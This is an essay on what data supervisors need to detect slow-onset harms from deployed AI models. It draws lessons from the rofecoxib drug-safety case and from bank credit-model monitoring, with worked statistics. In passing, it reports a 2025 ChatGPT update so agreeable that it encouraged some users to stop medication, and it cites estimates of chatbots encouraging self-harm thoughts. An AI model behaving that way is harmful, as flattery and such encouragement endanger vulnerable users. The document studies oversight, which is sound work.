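# What information supervisors need from a deployed AI model to detect slow-onset harms

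## Why slow harms escape supervisors

Organisations use AI models to screen job applicants, flag hospital patients who may be getting worse, decide on loans and answer questions from the public. Developers test these models before release, but only under the conditions they thought of. A model's effects on people after release depend on who uses it, for what and for how long. Post-deployment monitoring is the collection of data on a model while it is in use. Much of it is designed to detect acute failures, such as an outage or a dangerous answer. An acute failure happens at a specific time, and someone usually notices it. A slow-onset harm builds up gradually across many people or decisions, so no single event reveals it.

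A supervisor who waits for complaints can miss slow harms, just as a water inspector who waits for phone calls will miss lead contamination. A burst main floods the street, and someone phones the utility within minutes. Nobody phones when old lead pipes add a little lead to the water of ten thousand homes, because the water still looks clean. The damage appears only when somebody compares children's blood tests between districts.

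AI supervisors (public authorities, or monitors they appoint, that oversee an organisation using or supplying a model) often have difficulty detecting slow harms. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, trace this difficulty to observability, attribution and measurement. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgment leaves no comparable record. If someone grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, the isolation may have driven the use, or both. Measuring the change requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a period. An average can hide harm to a subgroup, and careless division into subgroups produces false alarms. The paper is a position paper that argues from social media research, and it does not claim that repeated use of AI is harmful.

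People who catalogue AI failures also struggle to record slow harms. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who help edit a public catalogue of AI incidents, reviewed more than 750 of its entries in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). One of their hard cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. The editors could not say when the incident began or ended, or whether it was one incident or one per family. Harms that are spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level" are even harder to catalogue. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports that its data probably undercount slow harms such as emotional dependency, because these rarely produce an event that anyone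 could report.

### Who holds the data

Evidence of a slow harm usually exists but is scattered. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces it along the supply chain. The developer knows how it built the model and when it changed it. The host, which runs the model on its servers, processes every request, though its customers expect it not to read them. One company may have several of these roles. For example, OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, hosts them and provides the application. If a developer publishes a model's weights for download, anyone with suitable hardware can host it, and usage data may be spread across many small operators.

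The deploying organisation (the hospital, bank or employer) holds the information that matters most for detecting slow harms: the individual decisions, the cases where staff disregarded the model and sometimes what later happened to the people affected. But it sees only its own cases. Stein and colleagues give the example of a few AI systems that screen CVs for many companies. A bias in one of these systems could recur at every employer that uses it and look negligible at each.

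Affected people know what happened to them but have no one to compare themselves with. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that someone a system has treated badly may be unable to tell whether their case is isolated or part of a pattern.

The supervisor has only public sources and whatever the others send. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), private companies hold most of the information on how AI systems perform after release, and policymakers cannot access it. Disclosure has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers out of 100, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that the use and impact of models after release were among the most opaque areas. Not all of this is evasion, since usage logs contain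 personal data, and figures on who uses a model for what are valuable to competitors. But a supervisor who relies on voluntary disclosure may, as Stein and colleagues warn, hear most from the companies most willing to share information. There is no reason to expect those companies' models to cause the most harm.

### What a count of reports can mean

Suppose that reports do arrive. How many should a supervisor expect?

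expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as decisions, conversations, miles or patient-years. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. Reporting propensity is the share of harmful events that anyone reports. The identity follows from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, who observe that raw incident counts mix these three quantities. (Mistaken reports would add a further term.)

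If a model makes a million decisions a month, harms one person per thousand decisions, and has 2% of those harms reported, the supervisor should expect 20 reports a month. The expected number rises to 40 if the model makes two million decisions, if it harms one person per five hundred decisions, or if a newspaper article prompts people to report 4% of harms. Only the higher harm rate means that the model has become more dangerous. Doubling the number of decisions also doubles the number of people harmed, but the risk per decision stays the same. Doubling the reporting rate changes only the number of reports. If harm doubles while people become half as likely to report it, the expected number of reports stays at 20.

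Published incident counts can be read in all these ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 new entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. It also warns that the database leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. Use of AI grew over the same period, and press interest in it presumably did too. The two totals don't show how much each cause contributed to the rise.

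Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors for one harm. They estimated that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harm rate therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%, while total harm grew by two thirds. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve. The estimates are rough because they apply one company's published figures to the whole market, and the researchers' simulation gave only a 59% probability that exposure had risen and the harm rate had fallen. Even so, neither change could be inferred from the sixfold rise in entries alone.

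Reporting propensity is the hardest factor to measure, because nobody has a list of the harms that went unreported. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied this problem using reports about New York's street trees. A neighbourhood that sends few reports of damaged trees may have healthy trees or residents who rarely report damage. They proved that their data could not separate these two explanations without duplicate reports of the same problem. The first report establishes that a problem exists, so they estimated the reporting rate by dividing the number of further reports before the city responded by the time that passed. After controlling for the type of problem, they found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported at three times the rate of residents of Queens. This method is hard to apply to AI decisions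 such as loan rejections, because each rejection usually has only one witness, whereas hundreds of people walk past a fallen tree.

Comparing groups partly avoids this difficulty. If a group makes up 10% of applicants but 17.5% of the people who report harm, it appears among reports 1.75 times as often as its size would suggest. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the population average, its true harm rate is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Dai and colleagues prove the general form of this bound. On vaccine and mortgage data, their method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data originally used to find them. However, the 1.25 figure is an assumption, and the comparison cannot detect a harm that affects every group equally.

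People's propensity to report also varies with the kind of harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this fault was well suited to social media because it affected everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that hurts a small group in an unremarkable way doesn't get that publicity.

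### Four kinds of information

Supervisors can ask for more than a count of complaints. Four kinds of information recur across medicine, finance and public administration, and each relates differently to the harm rate.

Outcomes by group show what happened to people after a model's decision or advice, broken down by age band, sex, ethnicity or district. They depend least on how likely people are to report problems, because they cover everyone, not just those who complain. But they tend to arrive late, and they require an outcomes analysis to link the model's outputs to what later happened.

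Drift figures measure change over time in a model's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and real outcomes. An organisation can compute the first two immediately, but the third only once outcomes are known. Drift does not always cause harm, and a model that was harmful from its first day can stay harmful without drifting.

The override rate is the share of a model's recommendations that staff reject, and the reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer changes. Both reflect the judgment of people who have looked at actual cases, but they also depend on how free staff feel to disagree and on who appeals.

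An incident report records one event in which a system caused, or nearly caused, harm. It can explain a failure in more detail than any statistic. But existing incident frameworks mostly assess each event on its own, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes, so a pattern of individually minor events can stay below every legal threshold.

### A test for reporting theatre

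Reporting theatre is reporting whose content would be much the same whether or not harm was growing. A likelihood ratio makes the idea exact:

likelihood ratio = P(this report, if harm is growing) / P(this report, if harm is not growing)

By Bayes' rule, a supervisor should multiply this ratio by the prior odds that harm is growing. A ratio of 4 turns even odds into 4 to 1, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. A long report by an honest author can therefore still be theatre in this sense.

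Consider the report that supervisors probably find most reassuring, "no incidents this month". Suppose that people report 1% of harms, independently of one another, and that monthly harms double from 10 to 20. The chance that nobody reports any of 10 harms is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90%. For 20 harms it is about 82%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90, and a supervisor who began at even odds should now put the chance that harm has doubled at a little over 47%. The empty report is almost worthless, and the reason is the low reporting propensity:

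| Share of harms that people report | Chance of an empty month, 10 harms | Chance of an empty month, 20 harms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

With half of all harms reported, silence would be excellent evidence of safety. At 1% it takes a full year of empty months to bring the ratio down to 0.30, and if harm really has doubled, 240 people have suffered by then. Even this slow progress requires the supervisor to know that the share is 1%. If it is 0.1%, the same silent year has a ratio of 0.89. A month with at least one report is better evidence, with a ratio of about 1.9. That might count towards a signal, meaning a pattern strong enough to justify investigation but not proof of harm. (How many cases it takes to tell a doubling from chance is a matter of statistical power,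 which comes up with the painkiller rofecoxib.)

Some reports have a ratio of exactly 1 by construction. Examples are the number of staff who completed training and the model's score on a pre-release test, since neither figure depends on what happens to people afterwards. Selection has a similar effect, because a company that tracks thirty measures and may choose which five to send can nearly always find five that look fine.

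A rise in incident database entries is poor evidence that models are becoming more harmful per use if AI use and press coverage are also increasing, because entries would then be likely to rise either way. A supervisor therefore has to decide beforehand whether "growing" harm means total harm or harm per use, since the same report can be informative about one and nearly useless for the other.

### The state of monitoring methods

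How far has the field got with methods that would pass such a test? The broadest survey is NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For this document, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 staff of federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 participants. They also reviewed 87 papers. They then sorted what people had said and written into six categories of monitoring:

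- functionality (does the system continue to work as intended?)
- operational (does it maintain consistent service?)
- human factors (is it transparent to the people who use it, and of high quality?)
- security (is it secure against attack and misuse?)
- compliance (does it adhere to the relevant rules?)
- large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?)

Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are "nascent". Several of the gaps they list apply directly to slow harms. Practitioners struggle to detect drift, and the true outcomes they would check a model against often come late, cost a lot or never come. Tracking performance over long periods adds to the burden. Incident logs do not capture harms spread over large numbers of people, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. They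 also mentioned the lack of incentives to report, and Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to meet it.

Rao and colleagues studied opinion and literature, focusing on generative AI, and their search stopped at June 2025. They did not check which method would have caught a known harm. Their study is therefore good evidence that practitioners lack agreed methods, but much weaker evidence that no good methods exist. They acknowledge that relevant research from outside AI may be going unnoticed. Drug safety is an obvious place to look, since regulators there have spent decades searching for harms that no single patient's case could reveal.

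## The heart risk of the drug rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis, acute pain and period pain. It belonged to a new class of drugs, the COX-2 inhibitors, which were meant to relieve pain without the stomach ulcers and bleeding that older anti-inflammatory drugs can cause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. More than 80 million people had taken it by then, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

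Many people who take arthritis drugs are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so no single heart attack, however obvious, could show that rofecoxib was responsible. Detecting the risk required counting heart attacks across many patients, and the case is useful to supervisors because several groups did this in different ways. Randomised trials revealed the risk, and studies of insurance records gave some support to their findings. Doctors' voluntary reports, the traditional basis of drug surveillance, contributed almost nothing until after the drug was withdrawn.

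### From approval to withdrawal

Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, described the history to the US Senate in November 2004. About 5,000 patients had taken rofecoxib in the studies before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to confirm that the drug was easier on the stomach. It randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or to naproxen, an older painkiller. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, give the result: 45 patients on rofecoxib had a serious event such as a heart attack or stroke, against 20 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38. For heart attacks alone the figures were 0.5% and 0.1%, according to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement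 Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

The FDA had these results by June 2000. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so the results could mean either that rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them. The second explanation, which had some evidence behind it, prevailed at first. Mukherjee and colleagues note that naproxen suppresses blood clotting in laboratory tests about as strongly as low-dose aspirin, and that a related painkiller had cut heart attacks by 70% in one trial.

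But naproxen could explain the VIGOR result on its own only if it prevented four in five heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), a pooled analysis in the Lancet, estimated that naproxen reduced the risk by about 14%. It also combined the randomised trials of rofecoxib in the order they finished. By the end of 2000, the combined trials already gave a relative risk of 2.30, based on 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. There was little evidence that this result depended on whether the comparison group took naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. The analysis concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

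Early figures like these are unstable. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* summarises a separate analysis of placebo-controlled trials that counted deaths as well as clotting events. The rate ratio was 2.18 by December 2000, 1.35 six months later and 1.43 by September 2004, so the excess risk shrank as data came in but did not disappear.

In August 2001, the FDA began partly funding a study of the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large US health insurer and care provider, and in April 2002 it approved a stronger warning on the drug's label. The study's results, which associated the highest dose with a raised heart risk, appeared in August 2004. Kweder defended the wait, saying that published record studies disagreed with one another and were hard to interpret because of smoking and aspirin use, and that a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients had found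 no increase in risk after 14 months. The FDA thought the long placebo-controlled trials already under way offered the best chance of an answer.

One of those trials, APPROVe, tested whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps by comparing 25 mg a day with placebo in 2,587 patients. Its safety board stopped it early. In the final analysis, 59 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of a cause the trial counted, compared with 34 on placebo, HealthDay reported. The relative risk was broadly constant over time, although in the data Merck took to the FDA in 2004 it had appeared to rise only after 18 months. The FDA did not order the withdrawal, according to its *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

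Researchers designed both trials to study effects on the stomach or bowel. Without these trials, regulators would have had to find the heart risk in voluntary reports or health records.

### How regulators search voluntary reports

Doctors, patients and manufacturers send reports of suspected drug reactions to national agencies, which share them with the World Health Organization's database, VigiBase. The reports reveal neither exposure nor reporting propensity, so analysts compare them with other reports. This is disproportionality analysis, and *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by Italian and Swedish specialists, describes how it works:

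1. Someone suspects that a drug caused an event and reports it. Staff label the event with a standard medical term and try to remove duplicates.
2. For each pair of a drug and an event, software sorts all the reports into a two-by-two table.
3. The software calculates how far the pair is over-represented and compares the result with a threshold.
4. If the pair passes, clinicians check whether the reaction is already known and read the individual reports. Only a pair that survives this check deserves the name of signal and a proper study.

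The table looks like this:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of all other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the event's share of the drug's reports with its share of everyone else's:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

ROR = ad/bc

A common rule flags a pair if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of departure from chance) of at least 4. Another rule requires the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to exceed 1.

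For example, an invented drug might have 1,000 reports in a database that also holds a million reports on other drugs. Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare condition in which the skin blisters and peels, accounts for 5 of the drug's reports and 500 of the million. The PRR is 0.5% divided by 0.05%, or 10, and chi-square is about 32. Even three reports would have been enough, with a PRR of 6 and a chi-square of about 8.

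Suppose a painkiller increases its users' heart attacks by half, and heart attacks make up 2% of reports on other drugs. If the painkiller were harmless, it would have 20 heart-attack reports and 980 others. Instead, it has 30 and 980. The PRR is (30/1,010)/0.02 = 1.49 and the ROR is 1.5. The painkiller produced ten extra reports, about twice as many as the drug that damages skin, but both ratios are still below 2. Ten times as much data would not change either ratio.

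The confidence-interval rule does slightly better, because the ROR's lower limit is 1.04, just above 1. But that result assumes that doctors report heart attacks in painkiller users as readily as other events. If they are half as likely to suspect the drug, 15 reports arrive instead of 30, the ROR falls to 0.75, and the painkiller appears to protect the heart.

Small counts cause the opposite problem. A regulator screens thousands of pairs, and some will have enormous ratios by chance. If 0.01 reports are expected for a pair and one arrives, the observed count is 100 times the expected one. Bayesian methods assume that most pairs have a ratio near 1 and move each estimate away from 1 only as far as the data justify. A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. One report against 0.01 expected then gives 1.5/0.51, or about 3, while 100 reports against 1 expected give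 100.5/1.5, or 67, although the raw ratio is 100 in both cases.

Analysts commonly use two such methods. The information component is the logarithm of an observed-to-expected ratio. The gamma-Poisson shrinker fits its starting assumption to the whole database, and analysts usually flag a pair when the lower end of a 90% interval for the ratio, called EB05, reaches 2. Shrinkage prevents many false alarms from rare coincidences, but it doesn't help detect the painkiller's risk, since the painkiller's ratio is still 30.5/20.5 = 1.49.

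### What the reports on rofecoxib recorded

Mukherjee and colleagues found that by October 2000 the FDA's database contained 26 US reports of heart attacks in rofecoxib users and 37 in users of its rival celecoxib. Nobody could tell from these numbers whether either drug was dangerous.

Patadia and colleagues later applied the gamma-Poisson method to VigiBase. Rofecoxib's EB05 for heart attacks first passed 2 in the last quarter of 2004, just after the withdrawal, and climbed to 48 in 2006, when nobody was taking the drug. Of the 2,422 heart attacks reported, 93% had happened before the withdrawal. The researchers attribute the surge in late reports to publicity and suggest that lawsuits may have encouraged people to report old cases. In terms of the reports identity, exposure had fallen to zero while reporting propensity had risen sharply.

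The 2004 date is somewhat doubtful. The first heart-attack report in the VigiBase data arrived in late 2003, but the FDA already had 26 three years earlier. The listed event terms include acute and silent heart attacks but not plain "myocardial infarction". That omission and delays in forwarding reports to VigiBase may each explain part of the gap. With a broader search, the reports might have crossed the threshold earlier. Still, according to Kweder, the FDA learned of the risk from trials and record studies, not voluntary reports.

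Specialists have a more basic objection to reading these ratios as risks, which is that the formula does not include exposure to the drug. If a drug caused every kind of reaction twice as often, a and b would both double and the PRR would not change. If a manufacturer fixed half of a drug's other side effects, b would fall and the heart-attack ratio would rise, with no change in heart attacks. Likewise, the share of a chatbot's incident reports that concerns self-harm can grow because complaints about something else have stopped. The same Italian and Swedish review cites comparisons of these ratios with properly measured relative risks, which found only moderate to weak correlations. The review also warns against treating the absence of a signal as an endorsement of safety, but it calls the method irreplaceable for rare and unpredictable reactions.

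In *Comparative Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods*, a conference abstract from May 2026, Duru, Ezeja and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that tested disproportionality methods against machine learning on reference sets of reactions. Disproportionality methods found between 18% and 75% of the true reactions. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a true reaction above a false one, ranged from 0.46 to 0.69, where chance would give 0.5. Machine learning scored between 0.52 and 1.0 and did better in nine of the 12 studies. In one of them, it detected four of five reactions within the first year, while disproportionality methods detected none.

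These ranges combine results from different databases and reference sets, and researchers who build a new method tend to publish when it outperforms existing ones. A better algorithm also can't detect heart attacks that no doctor reported.

### Counting events in a population with known exposure

Insurers and health services have records of who received a drug, when, and what happened to them afterwards, information that voluntary reports lack. Analysts can use these records to estimate how many heart attacks these people would have had without the drug, and how large an excess would be unlikely to occur by chance.

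Suppose the baseline rate is known and implies E events. If the drug multiplies the rate by R, the expected number is R × E. Independent events follow a Poisson distribution, and the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever its mean. A one-sided 5% test therefore raises an alarm when

√count > √E + 1.645/2

For an 80% chance of an alarm, the typical count under the raised rate must lie another 0.842 standard deviations above that line:

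√(R × E) = √E + (1.645 + 0.842)/2

Solving for E gives

E = [1.243 / (√R − 1)]²

The table converts E into patient-years, using the heart-attack rate of 0.52% a year that Mukherjee and colleagues took from the placebo groups of four aspirin trials:

| Relative rate | Expected events needed | Patient-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1,700 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 6,000 |
| 1.2 | 170 | 33,000 |
| 1.1 | 650 | 125,000 |

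Detecting an excess risk half as large takes roughly four times as much data, which helps explain why studies before approval miss such harms. If the 5,000 patients who took rofecoxib in those studies had each taken it for three months, they would have had six or seven heart attacks at the baseline rate, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of that rate.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. The hypothetical model described earlier causes 1,000 harms a month, of which people report 20. A supervisor with complete outcome data could detect a 10% rise in harms in about three weeks. A supervisor who relies on the reports would need 32 months, and the share of harms that people report would have to stay constant throughout.

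These calculations depend on the baseline rate. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the annual heart-attack rate among VIGOR's rofecoxib patients, 0.74%, was statistically significantly higher than the 0.52% in the aspirin trials. But VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself increases the risk of heart attack, as the researchers acknowledge. If the assumed baseline is 10% too low, a harmless drug looks like one with a relative rate of 1.1. At 650 expected events, the test then raises a false alarm 80% of the time, and more data makes the error more likely. Analysts can instead measure the baseline in a comparison group. If the groups are the same size, the number of expected events needed in each doubles, to about 61 for a relative rate of 1.5 and 1,300 for 1.1. The two groups must still be alike in everything else that affects the heart.

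### Looking more than once

The calculation assumes that the data are tested only once. A supervisor who wants an early warning will test every month, and each test can raise a false alarm. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level, each on new data, give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Testing the running total each month increases that chance less, because successive totals overlap, but the chance still grows with every test.

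Sequential tests solve this by setting the error rate for the whole period of surveillance. The classical version, the sequential probability ratio test, tracks how much better a raised rate fits the data than the baseline rate does. The user has to choose the raised rate in advance. If they choose twice the baseline and the true rate is 1.3 times the baseline, the test may miss the harm.

The maximised version, maxSPRT, removes the choice by using whichever raised rate fits the data best at each look. For n observed events and E expected ones, its statistic is

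LLR = n × ln(n/E) − (n − E)

when n exceeds E, and zero otherwise. The analyst sets a critical value so that the chance of ever crossing it by accident, up to a planned end date, is 5%. Thirty events against 20 expected give an LLR of 2.2. A single test at the 5% level would call that significant, since it needs only about 1.35. A sequential plan must set a higher bar. If the bar were 3.5, surveillance would continue, and 60 events against 40 expected (an LLR of 4.3) would cross it. The higher bar is the price of being allowed to look at any time, and the supervisor pays it in extra events before an alarm.

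Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, tested this kind of surveillance on historical insurance claims from nine US health plans. They examined five drug-event pairs with a known association and two without one as controls. The test flagged four of the five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and neither of the controls, though two controls are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Rofecoxib, one of the drugs studied, was on the market for 64 months, so detection within that range would have come at least two years before its withdrawal.

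### How soon could health records have flagged rofecoxib?

Patadia and colleagues searched seven European databases of medical records covering 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, the relative risk of a heart attack during rofecoxib use was 4.5. This was well above the figure from most of the trials, and it later settled at around 2. The method did not correct for confounding, so some of the early excess may be because people with weaker hearts were more likely to receive the drug. Patadia and colleagues estimate that obtaining the data would have taken another six months to a year.

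Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice records and two designs that handle confounding better. The nested case-control design compared rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not, to see which group was more likely to be taking the drug at the time. It first detected the harm three years after launch. The case-crossover design compared each patient's rofecoxib use just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months, so fixed characteristics such as genes cancel out. It detected the harm after two years. However, a general rise in prescribing can look like a harmful effect in this design, because people are then more likely to be taking the drug later than earlier. The researchers also cite a Danish study with a similar pattern, in which a method that compares patients with themselves took 18 months and a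 conventional cohort took three and a half years.

Without linked records, a supervisor might have noticed a rise in heart attacks but could not have identified the cause from admissions data alone. *The Tell-Tale Heart* examined admissions to two Boston hospitals. Heart-attack admissions rose more than two standard deviations above normal in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, and the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. This timing is suggestive, but random variation alone would push admissions above that limit in two or three of the study's 111 months.

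| Evidence on rofecoxib | When it pointed to a heart risk |
|---|---|
| VIGOR trial | 2000 |
| European health records (Patadia and colleagues) | Third quarter of 2000, plus up to a year for data access |
| Pooled trials (*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*) | End of 2000 |
| British records, case-crossover (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | 2001 |
| British records, nested case-control (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | 2002 |
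| APPROVe trial and withdrawal | September 2004 |
| Voluntary reports in VigiBase (Patadia and colleagues) | Last quarter of 2004 |

Most of these dates are reconstructions by people who knew which drug and which event to examine. A regulator in 2000 would have had to watch many drugs and events at once. Testing 1,000 harmless drug-event pairs at the 5% level would have produced about 50 false alarms. An early alarm also wouldn't have settled the matter, since VIGOR had already raised one in 2000 and people found an innocent explanation for it. I think the strongest case for records is that researchers could have used them to test that explanation years sooner, by comparing rofecoxib users with people who took neither rofecoxib nor naproxen.

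Methods that compare people with themselves work best when exposure comes and goes and the event has a clear date, as with an occasional painkiller and a heart attack. *Signal detection for recently approved products* tested a related self-controlled design on three other medicines. The design flagged all the acute events but was less successful with outcomes that develop slowly. Growing dependence on a chatbot would be even harder to detect this way, because it has no clear date of onset and a daily user has few periods without exposure.

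### What Sentinel has delivered

In 2007, Congress responded to the demand for better surveillance by requiring the FDA to build an active system for identifying drug risks. The FDA built Sentinel, a network of insurance-claims databases. It reached full-scale operation in 2016 and covered at least 100 million people, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*.

In minutes of a meeting with the drug industry, the FDA lists 784 completed analyses since 2016. It credits Sentinel with contributing to 12 labelling changes, four public safety communications and one product withdrawal, among other things. These regulatory actions are better evidence of Sentinel's usefulness than the number of analyses, which measures only activity. However, the list does not separate harms that Sentinel found first from those it confirmed after someone else had reported them. An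 analysis that correctly clears a drug is also useful, so a low ratio of actions to analyses isn't a failure in itself.

The FDA often cannot use Sentinel to answer its question. Before requiring a manufacturer to run a new safety study, the agency must decide whether Sentinel's analysis system would be sufficient. When it is not, the FDA mostly cites the limits of claims data and gaps in methods. Insurance claims record what someone billed for, so they are a poor source of information on things like smoking or medicines bought without a prescription. The agency says that linking claims to other records has solved many of these problems in pilot work.

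Routine searching for unsuspected increases in common events, such as heart attacks, has made less progress. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* reports that its authors knew of no national or regional system that searched health records for such increases as systematically as regulators screen voluntary reports.

The FDA now plans a successor, Sentinel 3.0, which would move the data from the participating organisations to a central platform. The agency was still doing market research for the new system in 2026, according to HigherGov's *Sentinel 3.0 2026 Updated Market Research*. Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026) records a temporary contract announced in March 2026 to keep the existing system running.

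## How bank supervisors watch credit models

To find rofecoxib's heart risk in health records, researchers had to link each prescription to what later happened to the patient. A bank that uses a model in lending already holds most of the equivalent record. It knows every applicant's score, whether it approved them, and whether the people it approved repaid. US bank examiners can inspect these records, a power that few supervisors of AI have.

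Banks have also been doing this for a long time. A credit-scoring model uses information such as past debts and missed payments to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. The score influences whether the bank lends and at what price (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how to monitor these models in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance for every kind of model, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know as SR 11-7. The agencies replaced both documents in April 2026, but the two remain the clearest account of this kind of monitoring.

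### From the inventory to the examiner

Suppose a bank buys a model to score credit-card applications. It first enters the model in an inventory, which lists the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned checks. Examiners need this inventory to know which models to ask about.

People who did not build the model then look for faults in it. SR 11-7 calls this "effective challenge" and says it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives, and a junior analyst whom managers ignore has no influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for cases in which a review had changed a model or its use. Such cases are much better evidence than the number of reviews completed, since a bank can complete many reviews without changing anything.

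Once the model is in use, the bank produces two sets of reports. Front-end reports describe applicants and their scores, so they are available almost immediately. Back-end reports describe how borrowers repaid and how staff departed from the model's recommendations. The OCC advised large lenders to produce reports at least quarterly.

If the results look bad, risk staff should tell senior management and have the authority to restrict the model's use. Examiners read the reports when they examine the bank. The FDIC (2024), the federal agency that insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, tells its examiners to expect managers to validate models regularly, review how overrides perform and act when a model deteriorates. But SR 11-7 set no drift figure or default rate at which a bank had to alert its supervisor, so how early an examiner hears of a problem depends largely on what the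 examiner asks.

### The population stability index

The usual front-end measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides scores into bands and compares the share of people in each band now with the share when it developed the model:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the actual share in band i and eᵢ is the expected share. The difference and the logarithm are both positive if a band has grown and both negative if it has shrunk, so every change adds to the total rather than cancelling out a change in another band.

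By custom, a PSI below 0.10 means that the population is stable, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher suggests that the bank may need a new model. Suppose that the new cardholders of the invented bank have changed like this:

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| High | 30% | 40% | 0.029 |
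| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.069 |

The total of about 0.07 counts as stable, although a tenth of the borrowers have moved from the bottom band to the top.

The thresholds come from a 1990s credit-scoring textbook and are not adjusted for sample size. According to Real World Data Science's *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (2026), most credit teams compare the PSI with a fixed threshold as though the figure were exact, and a week with few applications can look like drift. If nothing has changed and both samples are random, the PSI behaves roughly like a chi-square variable multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. With three bands and 100 people in each sample, chance would produce a PSI of 0.07 or more about one time in six. With 10,000 in each, chance would produce a PSI above 0.0012 only 5% of the time, so a PSI of 0.07 would be unmistakable evidence of a real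 change.

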